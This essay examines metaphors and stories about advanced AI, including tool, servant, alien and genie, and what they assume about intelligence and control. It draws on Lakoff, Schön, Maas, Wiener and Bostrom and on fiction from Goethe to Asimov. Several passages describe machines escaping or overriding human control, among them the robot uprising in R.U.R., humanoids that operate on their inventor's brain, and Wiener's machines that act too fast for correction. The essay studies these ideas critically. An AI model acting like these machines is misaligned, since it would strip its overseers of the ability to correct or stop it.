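# Stories and metaphors about advanced AI, and what they assume about intelligence and control

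## What is a framing, and how does it carry assumptions?

People compare artificial intelligence (AI) to a tool, a servant, a brain, a genie, an alien or a new species. These comparisons appear in novels and films, in AI researchers' arguments, and in courts' reasoning. Each one is a framing, a way of presenting a thing that makes some of its features prominent and hides others. Framings matter more than usual for advanced AI because part of the subject does not exist yet, so nobody can observe it directly.

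Writers on AI have told two different stories from the same premise, that we will soon be dealing with an intelligence that is not human. In one, a superior alien civilisation arrives in thirty years. In the other, a strange alien will work for you for free. The second story comes from Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in business and teaching.

Someone who hears AI described as the arrival of a superior civilisation probably comes away believing that AI will appear at roughly one date, as one party with one will, and with aims it formed elsewhere before anyone here had a say. They would probably also assume it could overpower us, since "superior" usually means that when applied to civilisations. Preparation or defence then seems the sensible response. Someone who hears AI described as a free worker is more likely to believe that the intelligence is already here, does what people ask, and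 has no living costs and apparently no wishes. They would see themselves as its employer, with only the choice of what work to give it.

Nobody stated these assumptions. The free worker is a resource framing, which presents an intelligence mainly as something to use for its abilities or knowledge. The arrival is a threat framing, which presents it mainly as a competitor or enemy that may overpower us. Both describe the intelligence as coming from far away. Companies build today's AI systems, largely from human writing, and sell access to them, but a listener could accept either story without thinking about a company.

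### Source, target and entailment

The usual account of how framings carry unstated beliefs comes from linguistics. *Metaphors we live by* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003; first published in 1980) defines the essence of metaphor as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". In TIME IS MONEY, time is the target, the thing people are trying to understand, and money is the source, which supplies the terms. English speakers talk of spending time, budgeting it, investing it in a friend and running out of it.

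An entailment is a conclusion that carries over from a metaphor's source to its target, often without anyone stating it. Money is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable commodities. So people who think of time as money also take time to be limited and valuable, and paying a worker by the hour seems natural to them. In any metaphor, some conclusions don't carry over. For example, people can't deposit time in a bank or get it back after wasting it.

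It is harder to notice what a metaphor leaves out. English speakers also talk about argument as war. They attack positions, defend their own, and win or lose. Lakoff and Johnson observe that in the heat of an argument, people lose sight of its cooperative side, such as the fact that their opponent is giving up valuable time to try to reach mutual understanding.

Lakoff and Johnson's political example is the closest to the AI case. During the 1970s energy crisis, President Jimmy Carter declared "the moral equivalent of war". The metaphor implied an enemy, which cartoonists drew in Arab headdress. It also implied that energy policy demanded sacrifices and took priority over other business. Lakoff and Johnson call the metaphor a licence for policy change. At the time, Amory Lovins, a writer on energy, was offering a metaphor that led to quite different policies: a choice between a "hard" path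 of fossil fuels and nuclear power and a "soft" path of sun, wind and water. But Carter had the power of the presidency, and Lakoff and Johnson quote a colleague's remark that "people in power get to impose their metaphors".

Accepting a metaphor also determines which questions make sense to people. They can answer whether Carter "won a major energy battle" only if they already believe there was a battle. Much talk about AI works the same way. People who think there is a race, with a finishing line and a prize, treat "Who is ahead in the race?" as a plain factual question, while others find it confused.

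Lakoff and Johnson also deny that any objective truth exists independent of a conceptual system. One can use their account of entailment without accepting this claim. Some of the beliefs people carry over to AI are about a piece of software, and those can be simply false. Their evidence also consists mainly of English expressions, which show how people talk but not how much a particular metaphor affects a particular decision. Psychologists have since tried to measure that effect by experiment.

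### When the name of a problem contains its remedy

Carter's war metaphor implied its own remedies. Donald Schön, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats this as a general feature of social policy in *Generative metaphor* (Schön, 1993), a chapter first published in 1979. He thought the hard part of policy is "problem setting", the way people describe what is wrong, more than choosing how to fix it. His example is slum housing, where he compares two stories about the same sort of neighbourhood. In one, the neighbourhood is diseased, a "blight", and the remedy for blight is to cut it out, so the planners clear the site. In the other, it is a natural community under threat, and the remedy is to protect and restore it. Neither group of planners feels it has chosen a remedy, because each sees its remedy as what the slum needs.

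A generative metaphor, in Schön's sense, carries a whole frame from one domain of experience to another and so produces new perceptions of a problem. Many metaphors only repeat what people already see. According to *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, an encyclopedia entry from the Union of International Associations, Schön's main sign of a generative metaphor is that it seems obvious what is wrong and what needs fixing. He thought that an unnoticed metaphor works like a spell, and that people can weaken it by listing what it implies and asking whether each implication suits the case.

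The two stories about aliens fit this account well. If we describe AI as an arriving civilisation, the remedies are early warning, defence and perhaps diplomacy, but if we describe it as a free worker, the remedy for almost any problem is better delegation. An audience that has accepted one description will find the proposals based on the other irrelevant.

Schön also held that facts cannot resolve such frame conflicts, since each side has already selected its facts through its metaphor. That seems too strong, because some facts bear on both sides' stories. For example, a planner can ask the residents of a slum whether they want to stay. Similarly, people who think of AI as a tool and people who think of it as an alien disagree partly about whether AI systems ever pursue aims that nobody gave them, and researchers can test for that. Schön's point still holds in part, since someone who has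 adopted the tool framing is unlikely to run the test.

### Metaphor, analogy, thought experiment, story

All four of these carry entailments, but they go wrong in different ways and a critic has to answer them differently.

People usually don't notice the metaphor in a familiar phrase. AI companies and governments, for example, call the most capable current systems "frontier models". In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), Matthijs Maas notes that "frontier" suggests danger and opportunity, and perhaps a wild space with little organised oversight. The phrase can therefore imply that the law does not reach these models, even though the people using it are not asserting that. The right response to a metaphor is to state what it implies and see whether anyone wants to defend it.

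Someone who uses an analogy as an argument claims that two things are alike and draws a conclusion from the likeness. For example, they might argue that if we would start preparing now for a civilisation due to arrive in thirty years, we should start preparing now for AI. A critic of this argument looks for a difference between the two cases that undermines the conclusion. One candidate is that people are building AI themselves and could build it differently.

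In a thought experiment, we assume some conditions and work out what would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips and which is capable enough to harm everyone in pursuing it. The case isolates the claim that great ability could go with a trivial aim. The useful objections are that this combination is impossible or that disaster would not follow from it, so it doesn't matter whether any company would want that many paperclips. In *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025), on her blog Making Science Public, Brigitte Nerlich lists the paperclip maximiser among metaphors for AI. It does work as a metaphor in public debate, where people remember the dangerous machine but forget the claim it was meant to isolate.

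A story adds characters with motives, a conflict and an ending, which persuade readers without giving them an argument. Drama needs conflict, so an intelligence in a story tends to want something that someone else wants to keep from it. The ending shows who was right to trust whom. A reader may remember that ending as a sort of evidence about how such encounters go, even though an author chose it, quite possibly because a peaceful one would have been dull.

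### Four questions to put to any framing

Four questions bring out most of what any framing assumes: what intelligence is, where the goals of the mind it describes come from, who holds power over whom, and what is owed to that mind. The question about power is largely about control, the ability to set an agent's goals and to correct or stop it.

| Question | Tool | Servant | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|
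| What is intelligence? | A function that someone built in, like a calculator's arithmetic | Skill in carrying out orders, including grasping what the master meant | A general power that need not resemble human thought |
| Where do the mind's goals come from? | The user; the tool has none | The master, though a servant may also have private wishes | Its own history, before it met us |
| Who holds power over whom? | The user over the tool | The master over the servant, while obedience lasts | Open |
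| What is owed to the mind? | Nothing | Little or nothing, in the master's view | Open |

The table fairly closely matches what Maas thinks these comparisons emphasise to policymakers. He thinks "tool" emphasises reliability and engineering, and implies no special relation to the AI because it is not a subject. "Slave" emphasises that humans fully own and direct the AI and grant it no standing. "Alien" emphasises inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception. He classes tool and slave as comparisons about how we relate to AI, and alien as a comparison about what AI is. This explains how the same alien could appear in both tellings at the start. The word "alien" specifies where the mind comes from and that it is strange, but leaves power and obligation open, so the storyteller can add either an invasion or a job.

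The alien metaphor is also unusual because its source is unfamiliar, whereas in most metaphors the source is better known than the thing it describes. In *The Mirror and the Black Box*, an essay on AI in education, Mishra and Henriksen (2026) point out that people have long explained the mind by the impressive technology of the day: wax tablets for Plato, then clockwork, the telegraph and the computer. With chatbots, people now do the reverse and explain a machine by the mind, which everyone experiences but nobody understands. Mishra and Henriksen overstate the change when they call it unprecedented, since by their own account AI researchers have spoken for decades of systems that "learn" and "reason". One such researcher, Drew McDermott, mocked the habit as "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. People do at least have minds, but no one has met an alien, so whatever a listener carries over from aliens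 to AI has to come from fiction, or from the human history of conquest and trade on which the fiction draws.

People disagree about even "tool", the plainest of the three framings. Nerlich quotes a description of it as "perhaps the most insidious metaphor", because it seems neutral and so hides the values that went into the product. In a companion survey, Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, she reports the opposite view from a 2025 paper on radiology by Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch. They argue that calling a diagnostic system an "assistant" or "ally" shifts responsibility away from the doctor, while calling it a "tool" keeps responsibility where it belongs. Both views can be right, because people draw different conclusions from the same word. A radiologist may take "tool" as a reminder of her own duty, while a buyer may take it to mean that the product is neutral.

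### Fifty-five comparisons and what they do to policy

Maas's review collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five groups. The groups cover what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), how it works (an optimisation process, "autocomplete on steroids"), how we relate to it (tool, animal, slave, "mind children"), what people use it for (adviser, weapon, "the new electricity") and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a usurper of human decisions). Some of the terms are literal or nearly literal, such as "software", or "environmental pollutant" when the complaint is about the energy that training consumes.

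He argues that comparisons act at five stages of policymaking, beginning well before any law.

1. **Innovation.** After General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, the phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped to keep engineers and investors interested in electric vehicles.
2. **The study of effects.** Likening software code to legal text drew lawyers into studying what code does in society.
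3. **The regulatory agenda.** Campaigns that dwelt on gruesome injuries helped to get blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines banned.
4. **The policymaking process.** Officials who regard an AI system as a "product" reach for product-safety law, which does nothing about dangers that arise while a company is still developing the system.
5. **Legislation and the courts.** Judges often deal with a new technology by deciding which old one it resembles.

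The last stage has the clearest evidence, because lawyers argue by analogy in public. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders replied that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting and keeps no copy. The first comparison supports a claim of infringement, and the second supports a defense of fair use. Similarly, a US court that likens a chatbot to a search engine may grant its maker some of the protection that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services for what their users post, but it may hold the maker responsible if it thinks of the chatbot as producing its own content.

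At the earlier stages, it is difficult to tell whether a phrase caused a change or merely accompanied it. Vivid framings also do not always help set an agenda. Framings as vivid as those that worked against lasers and mines have done less for the campaign against "killer robots".

Maas says that, strictly speaking, a metaphor can only be more or less suitable for some purpose, not wrong. He doesn't recommend a best one, but would have policymakers ask which metaphors a discussion already relies on, what others were available, which features each emphasizes or obscures, and what regulation follows. This is good advice, but slightly too forgiving. The collage comparison included a claim about what is stored inside the model, and that claim is true or false regardless of purpose. Maas's own list of risks includes analogies that attribute to a technology traits it does not have.

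### How the comparisons have shifted

Nerlich has tried to track how AI metaphors change over time. With help from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, she drew up a taxonomy of public metaphors in August 2024 and another from the academic literature in 2025. She finds seven shifts between the two. Magical images such as the crystal ball and the djinn give way to material ones such as the blurry JPEG, fast food and plastic. Vague warnings ("double-edged sword") give way to specific harms, and attention moves from what AI does for a user to what it does to a society. Writers begin to notice that people who call a machine intelligent may also start to think of themselves as computers. They accept that the same metaphor can function differently in different settings, and they use metaphors for teaching and criticism as well as cataloguing them. They also rank metaphors by how human they make AI seem,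 from "calculator" up to "overlord".

Nerlich's comparison is a weak measure of how attitudes have changed. The earlier list comes from public talk, much of it marketing, and the later one comes from scholars, whose work involves criticism. Some of the move "from wonder to reckoning" would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind, and Nerlich herself says that different people are now making the metaphors. She adds that a better-informed optimism may now be following the criticism.

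Better evidence on the public comes from a study by Cheng and colleagues, described in her survey of the literature, which collected more than 12,000 metaphors over twelve months from a nationally representative sample of Americans. After ChatGPT arrived, people's metaphors portrayed AI as warmer and more human, but less competent. Ordinary Americans seem to have been moving towards seeing AI as something like a friendly but unreliable colleague, while academics were turning to comparisons with plastic and fast food.

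### What the comparisons are now about

Most of these comparisons today are about large language models, and judging what a framing hides requires a literal description of what these models are. A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that are set during training rather than written by programmers. Training has two main parts.

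In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast amount of text, including web pages, books, and computer code. At each point the model assigns some probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, and the penalty is −log *p*. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and this is repeated over trillions of words. A model that gets good at this task has learned grammar, many facts, and how different kinds of people and characters talk. But it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

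Post-training turns a pretrained model into a product. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then have it produce its own. Human raters, other models or automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, score those answers, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result is a fairly stable character, which researchers call a persona, that answers questions, declines some requests and calls itself "I". Developers also increasingly train models to act over long stretches of work by running programs or searching the web.

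Nerlich's survey cites a 2022 paper by Murray-Rust, Nicenboim and Lockton, who warn designers that "training" and "learning" are also metaphors, and that "learning" suggests a human way of generalising from examples. In literal terms, developers write penalties and scores, and often instructions in plain language too. The goals a model then tends to pursue depend on which behaviour those scores happened to favour, and developers have to find that out by testing. The text used in pretraining also includes a great deal of fiction about robots and aliens, so companies train AI partly on the stories people tell about it.

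## What do stories about artificial servants assume?

The oldest of those stories are about servants. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, traces imaginative thinking about intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*. There the smith-god Hephaestus owns golden handmaids who can think and speak, and three-legged tables that wheel themselves to the gods' feasts. Aristotle mentioned the tables in his *Politics*, where he wrote that masters would need no slaves if tools could do their work on command. Elsewhere he called a slave a living tool. For a Greek slaveholder, calling a machine a tool was nearly the same as calling it a servant, though the two descriptions look quite different today.

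Homer gives Hephaestus's handmaids only a few lines, probably because nothing goes wrong with them. In later stories, the master loses control, and how that happens depends on what each author thought a mind was.

### Orders carried out to the letter

In Goethe's ballad *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), a boy alone in his master's house enchants a broom to fetch water for a bath. The broom does this well, but when the tub is full, the boy realizes he has forgotten the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, and now two brooms fetch water. Then the old sorcerer comes home and stops them with a spoken command.

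The golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life with a holy word. In one tale about the golem of Prague, someone sends it for water without telling it when to stop, and it floods the house. In a version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, golems grow larger every day. Their makers destroy them by rubbing out one letter of the Hebrew word for "truth" on their foreheads, which leaves the word for "dead". One man lets his golem grow until he can't reach the letter. He orders it to pull off his boots and rubs out the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls on him and kills him.

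Intelligence in these tales is skill at a task without any understanding of its purpose. The servant's goal is to do whatever it was last ordered to do, and whoever knows the right words controls it. Nobody asks whether we might owe the servant anything. The tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, at least, is also fairly comforting, because the sorcerer controls the same broom without difficulty. The remedy in that tale is to master the craft and keep beginners away from it.

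In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a father wishes on a dried paw for £200. A man from the factory where his son works then comes to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering the family £200. The father asked clearly and got what he asked for, but he hadn't said that his son should live, because people don't list everything they want left alone. Unlike in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", no sorcerer comes home to undo the damage. The father wishes his son back, hears knocking at the door, and uses his last wish to make it stop.

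People who talk about AI as a "genie" usually mean something like the monkey's paw. But the best-known genie in the *Arabian Nights* spends centuries shut in a sealed vessel and vows to kill whoever lets him out. When a fisherman opens the vessel, the genie understands him perfectly well, but his captivity has given him goals of his own. The fisherman survives by taunting him into climbing back in.

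### The maker who runs away

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein never gives his creature an order. He runs out of the room when it opens its eyes. The creature learns to speak by listening to a family through a crack in a wall, and it reads Milton. When it rescues a girl from a river, a man shoots it. It strangles Victor's young brother, then asks Victor to make it a companion. Victor begins one but tears it to pieces because he fears the two would breed. The creature then kills Victor's closest friend and later his bride.

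Shelley's answers to the four questions have little in common with Goethe's. The creature has a general, humanlike intelligence, which includes a need for company. Its goals come from the way people treat it, not from its maker's design. As it says, "misery made me a fiend." Victor gives up the influence he had over it, and by the end it tells him that it is his master, though he created it. Much of the novel is about what Victor owes the creature, and the remedy Shelley suggests is to stay and bring it up.

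In public debate, "Frankenstein" now usually means a technology that turns on its inventor, and the moral is usually that he should not have built it. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that any artificial being will turn on its maker, which he regarded as a prejudice. In his stories, this fear gets robots banned on Earth, to the annoyance of the engineers who know how safe they are. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, applies the phrase more widely, to an ancient longing to create life and the accompanying anxiety that the creature will outgrow and dominate us. Both uses leave out Victor's desertion of the creature, although in the novel that is what makes it dangerous.

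### Workers who revolt, and servants who never stop

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that a serf owed his lord. In the play, a factory makes robots from artificial flesh and sells them as cheap labour. The inventor's nephew, an engineer, left out whatever a worker can do without, such as the wish to play the piano or go for a walk. The factory's engineers then start putting pain back in for business reasons, because robots that feel none damage themselves. A visitor named Helena, who wants to free the robots, persuades one scientist to make some of them more like people. The robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

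The company's directors think of intelligence as the capacity to work, and they believe robots can have it without wanting anything. The play's catastrophe happens because they are wrong. When the robots do acquire goals, they copy them from their owners, and one says he wants no master but wants to be master over others. Helena arrives asking what anyone owes the robots, and the directors find the question funny.

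Stories about artificial servants assume only two roles, servant and master, so a machine that stops serving has to become the master. According to Oxford University Press's blog (2018), newspapers in the time of the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected thinking machines to reduce people to "degenerate serfs" under an "aristocracy of super-minds". Prospect reports that Turing also said we should expect the machines to take control, citing Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). The surprise in Harry Bates's alien-visitor story "Farewell to the Master" (1940) comes from the same reversal of roles. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) finds that the choice between obedient service and rebellion still shapes arguments about AI. She suggests that this may explain why people who expect disaster and people who want to accelerate AI development agree that general AI is inevitable and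 disagree only about the outcome. That is a guess, and some people on both sides have reasons unrelated to such stories.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines called humanoids arrive in a town with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The directive isn't misleading, and the humanoids carry it out rather than revolt. Since people can hurt themselves with kitchen knives, cars and most hobbies, the humanoids take these over. They treat unhappiness as a medical problem. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy the distant machine that runs them, and fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful. The main character then assures them that he is perfectly happy too, and sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

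The humanoids are more competent than people at everything, and they pursue the kindly goals that Sledge carefully wrote for them. Yet they hold all the power, because every restriction they impose counts as a service. Sledge can no longer correct or stop them. Nobody in the story worries about what people owe the humanoids, only about what a guardian owes the people it guards besides safety.

### Why the robot in "Runaround" goes in circles

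Asimov was tired of robots that destroyed their makers. Engineers put insulation on wires and handles on knives, and he thought they would put safeguards in robots too. He set these out in full in "Runaround" (1942), as the Three Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
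3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury, where the equipment that shields them from the sun needs selenium. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to collect some from a pool seventeen miles away. Hours later they find Speedy running around the pool and singing Gilbert and Sullivan as if he were drunk.

Powell works out the cause. Donovan had casually asked for the selenium without saying that their lives depended on it, so the order has only a weak effect on Speedy. Speedy is also an expensive model, so the manufacturer has strengthened his Third Law. Gas around the pool can corrode him, and the danger grows as he gets closer. He approaches until self-preservation turns him back, then retreats until the order draws him in again.

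Asimov gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces the behaviour. Suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength *k*, and self-preservation pushes him back with strength *s*/*d*², where *d* is his distance from the pool. The two balance when *d* = √(*s*/*k*). If *k* is 1 and *s* is 4, Speedy gets no closer than 2 units. An urgent order, with *k* at 100, would have brought him to within 0.2 units, which we can assume is close enough to scoop up selenium. The balance fixes his distance from the pool but not his direction, so he can move sideways freely and traces a circle.

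The formula also explains why the first attempted rescue fails. The men throw acid near Speedy to produce more of the dangerous gas, hoping to drive him home. This amounts to raising *s* from 4 to 9, so he backs off to 3 units and circles there. Powell then walks out into sunlight that will kill him. The danger to Powell triggers the First Law, which overwhelms both other forces, and Speedy runs to save him. The men send Speedy out again with an order to get selenium no matter what, and he brings it.

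Speedy never disobeys. As written, the Laws are a strict ranking, in which any order beats self-preservation, however casually someone gives it. As built, they are forces that add up, and the manufacturer has turned one of them up to protect an investment. (Čapek's engineers wanted their robots to feel pain for much the same reason.) The failure lies in the gap between the rule people stated and the rule the machine runs on, so "Runaround" is closer to "The Monkey's Paw" than to *R.U.R.*

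The story also has older robots, which call the men "Master" and will not walk unless a man is riding them. Powell explains that their makers, fighting a ban on robots, built "good, healthy slave complexes" into them. In Asimov's world, then, the public's fear of rebellious machines led companies to sell conspicuously servile ones.

People have since cited the Three Laws as if they were a proposal. A US Navy report refers to them, and the European Parliament has invoked them. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, calls them "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and is slightly terrified that the Navy report mentions them. Her description is right, because Asimov made plots out of the ways the laws go wrong.

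### Four hopes and the fears that come with them

In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Dihal and the philosopher Stephen Cave identified four hopes, each paired with a fear, in about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked 1,078 people in the UK to rate their feelings about all eight from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, scores of 8 to 10 count as excited and 1 to 3 as concerned.

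| Hope | Excited / concerned | Paired fear | Excited / concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI-driven medicine lets us live forever | 25% / 21% | Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 8% / 38% |
| Ease: computers do more of our tasks | 29% / 13% | Obsolescence: machines replace the need for us | 8% / 51% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 11% / 30% | Alienation: we prefer AI to each other | 8% / 51% |
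| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 17% / 34% | Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 7% / 45% |

In each fear, the hope comes true but goes further than anyone wanted. Someone who replaces enough of a failing body to stay alive may no longer be the same person. A machine that can do all my chores can probably also do my job. A companion with no needs of its own makes other people seem like hard work. A weapon that can outwit my enemies may be able to outwit me too.

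Cave and Dihal think that control connects the hope and the fear in each pair. The hopes require increasingly capable machines, and they remain hopes only while people control those machines. In the summary of a lecture, Dihal says that the qualities machines would need to fulfil our hopes are the ones that would let them choose not to. This fits the fear of an uprising very well. It fits the fear of obsolescence less well, since a power loom could ruin a weaver without choosing anything. The weaver has lost control to the mill owner, regardless of the loom's intelligence.

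The survey also raises the question of whose hopes these are. Cave and Dihal class dominance and gratification as hopes, but more respondents were concerned than excited about each. Perhaps people who hear about smarter weapons imagine being a target. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* rereads the whole scheme by gender. The perfect companion is an obvious place to start, because storytellers have so often made her a woman whom a man builds or buys. By an oversight, the survey's description of obsolescence mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, so it overlapped with alienation, and we can't learn much from the two fears' equal scores.

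### From the monkey's paw to the control of machines

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), based an argument on the servant stories. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by attacking the belief, reassuring to many people, that a machine must always remain subject to its maker because nothing can come out of it that nobody put in. Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. Its programmer gave it a list of factors to consider, and it adjusted their weights by studying the record of past games. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat him, and he could not foresee its play even though he had chosen everything that went into it.

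Speed can also make a machine hard to control, because we control things by seeing how they turn out and adjusting. Wiener compares a fast machine's owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he can't sense the position of his limbs. Similarly, the owner may have an off switch but not learn in time that he needs it. Wiener says the sorcerer's apprentice might have drowned before finding the counter-spell if he had had to look it up in his master's library. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could likewise bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he discovers that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

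Norbert Wiener takes "The Monkey's Paw" as a warning that we should expect bad results when two agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose and one has told the other only part of it. His most serious example is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, since nobody could train it on real ones. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules even as the country is destroyed. So, he argues, if we use a machine that we can't interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

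Wiener lists the fisherman's genie among his literal-minded agents of magic. It doesn't belong there, because it bears a grudge, and his argument doesn't require a machine that bears a grudge or wants anything at all. The argument's weakest point is its condition that we can't effectively interfere with the machine. A real factory owner counts his stock, and an engineer can usually stop a machine, change the instructions and try again, which no one in a story about three wishes can do. How much the argument should worry us depends on how fast a system acts and how much of what it does we could undo.

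*Malevolent superintelligence*, an opinion piece in City AM, dismisses Bostrom's machine that makes paperclips at everyone's expense as "straight out of The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The machine does resemble the broom in that story, but an illustration's origin doesn't affect whether the argument works. To answer Wiener or Bostrom, a critic has to say which step of the argument fails.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divides possible systems into four types, two with names from the old stories. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on a broad, long-term mandate without waiting for instructions. A tool is supposed to have no more agency than a spreadsheet.

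These types differ mainly in where their supporters expect control to come from. With an oracle, they expect it to come from limiting the system to answering questions. But people act on the answers, so a manipulative answer can still affect the world, and whoever owns the oracle gains a great deal of power over everyone else. With a genie, they expect control to come from the pause between commands, but the pause gives little control if one command is enough to change the world. Bostrom thinks a useful genie would need to understand what its owner meant, as a good butler does, and might describe the likely result and ask for confirmation before acting. Designers could make a sovereign do the same, so the two types differ less than they seem to. Without that check, all control over a sovereign has to come from choosing its goal at the start, as it did for Sledge.

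Bostrom is not convinced that the tool is the safest type, even though something with no goals can't have the wrong ones. Software powerful enough to search for solutions to hard problems may return a plan that meets the stated criteria in a way nobody intended, as the monkey's paw did, and the search itself may start to behave like an agent. His typology is about power and doesn't address what anyone might owe an oracle or a genie, though elsewhere in the book he worries about developers mistreating digital minds.

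### Does the servant framing repeat slavery?

Wiener noticed how close his subject was to slavery. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, but he thought that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He added that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up directing their less intelligent Roman masters. Wiener granted that slavery is cruel, but his objection here was that it doesn't work as a means of control. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, he returned to the social effects of automation, and later in the book he warned readers not to expect a hammock to lie in while robot slaves waited on them.

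The example of the Greek slave in Rome may not apply to machines, though. He had purposes of his own before he was captured, so he used his intelligence to pursue them whenever he could. If great ability can go with any aim, as Bostrom assumes in his paperclip example, it could go with the aim of obeying. Perhaps nobody will manage to build such a machine, but we can't conclude that from the Roman example.

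Literary scholars make the moral charge that Wiener passed over. Kevin LaGrandeur, who writes on Renaissance literature, reads golems, artificial men and conjured spirits as artificial slaves. They extend a master's power beyond what his own body could do, so he comes to depend on something he may not be able to control. Gregory Hampton, in *Imagining Slaves and Robots* (2015), argues that Americans imagine robots in the place slaves once occupied, as workers they can own outright with a clear conscience. According to Resenha Crítica's *AI Narratives*, a review of an essay collection with that title, the idea of AI as a slave or a superhuman servant runs through the book's entire history. The medievalist E. R. Truitt describes machines that spy and police boundaries for the powerful. In one of her examples, described in *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans*, a knight in a twelfth-century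 romance has perfect control of two mechanical sentries, and other people suffer because the sentries bar anyone without noble blood from his pavilion.

In *Enslaved Minds*, her chapter in the same collection, Dihal discusses *R.U.R.* and the film *Blade Runner* alongside the history of slave revolts. She accepts that machines with muscle power raise no special moral problem, but thinks machines with mental faculties do. If human slaves were right to rebel, intelligent machines might be right to as well. This conclusion depends on what mental faculties include. A program that plans a delivery route does something that people once had to use their minds for, and hardly anyone thinks we have enslaved it.

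If robots stand in for slaves, it is odd that they are so often White. Cave and Dihal, in *The Whiteness of AI*, document this in films, stock photographs, humanoid robots and the voices of digital assistants. They argue that the habits of mostly White creators only partly explain it, because the same creators have not made every non-human character White. Ming the Merciless, the alien emperor in *Flash Gordon*, for example, is an East Asian stereotype. They also suggest that White audiences who imagine defeat by a superior being imagine a superior version of themselves, even in plots modelled on slave rebellions. Their other explanation is that in stories where machines provide a life of ease, a White machine takes over the household work that women of colour have disproportionately done, so the master can enjoy the service without having to meet those women.

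Cave and Dihal acknowledge that their evidence is interpretive. It includes two Google image searches from April 2020 and a list of well-known films. They use Whiteness to explain both machines that outrank humans and machines that serve them, so it isn't obvious which portrayals would count against the theory. After the philosopher Shelley Park responded with an analysis that considered more than race, they developed their view in *Race and AI*. They argue that because White people have claimed to represent humanity in general, White characters and White-looking machines can play almost any role, while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. This version is easier to test because someone could count the roles.

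In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson defends calling robots slaves, by which she means "servants you own". She argues that it is good to have servants provided that nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She adds that it would be wrong to let people believe their robots are persons, or to build robots that we would owe personhood to. On her view, what we owe a robot depends partly on its design, and designers should make sure that we owe it nothing.

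Her reasons are mostly about people. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not work, and well-educated colleagues kept telling her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. She worries that people with limited time for one another will spend it on machines they never have to consult. She also worries that if the law or the public can hold a robot responsible, its owners can escape responsibility, which she compares to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib and ignoring their commanders. Her more everyday example is an unstaffed railway station. When the train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or order a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved on wages, but it has also reduced its duty to passengers from what a person could reasonably do to what a ticket machine can do.

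The simplest objection is to Bryson's title. Slaves were always people whom others treated as things, so the word makes readers think of a person, which is what Bryson wants to avoid. She has since said that she regrets the title. "Servants you own" makes the same argument without this problem, although it sounds much less like an argument.

A more serious reply concerns control. Bryson writes that we determine robots' goals and behaviour, if only indirectly, by specifying how they acquire their intelligence. This is persuasive as a claim about responsibility, since robots exist only because people decided to make them. But the idea that we also control their goals is close to the belief that Wiener's checkers program refuted, and it fits no better with today's models, whose developers have to discover their goals by testing. A company can be entirely responsible for a system it does not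 control, but calling that system the company's servant is misleading.

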